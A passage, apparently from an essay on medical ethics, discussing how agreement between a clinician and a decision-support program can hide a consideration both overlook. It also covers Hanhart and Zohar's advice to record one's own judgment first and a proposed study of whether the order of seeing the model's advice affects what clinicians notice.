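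A clinician who disagrees with the program at least has a reason to look again. Hanhart and Zohar point out that she has no such reason when they agree, although her judgment and the program's output may both leave out the same consideration. If a doctor's first thought is that lucid patients may refuse treatment, the program's output of "respect, 99.8 percent" for the infectious woman will confirm it, and the doctor may never consider the risk to other patients.

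Hanhart and Zohar recommend that trainees record their own reading before they see the machine's. A doctor on a ward could likewise write down her verdict and the facts behind it before reading the program's advice. It is not yet clear how much this would help. In a randomised comparison using written cases and a language model, clinicians were about equally accurate whether they saw the model's assessment before or after forming their own. Either way, they did better than with conventional resources. But a written case already contains the facts its author considered relevant. To test whether the order affects what clinicians notice, researchers would have to leave the decisive fact out of both the written case and the program's input, so that clinicians could find it only by visiting the patient.
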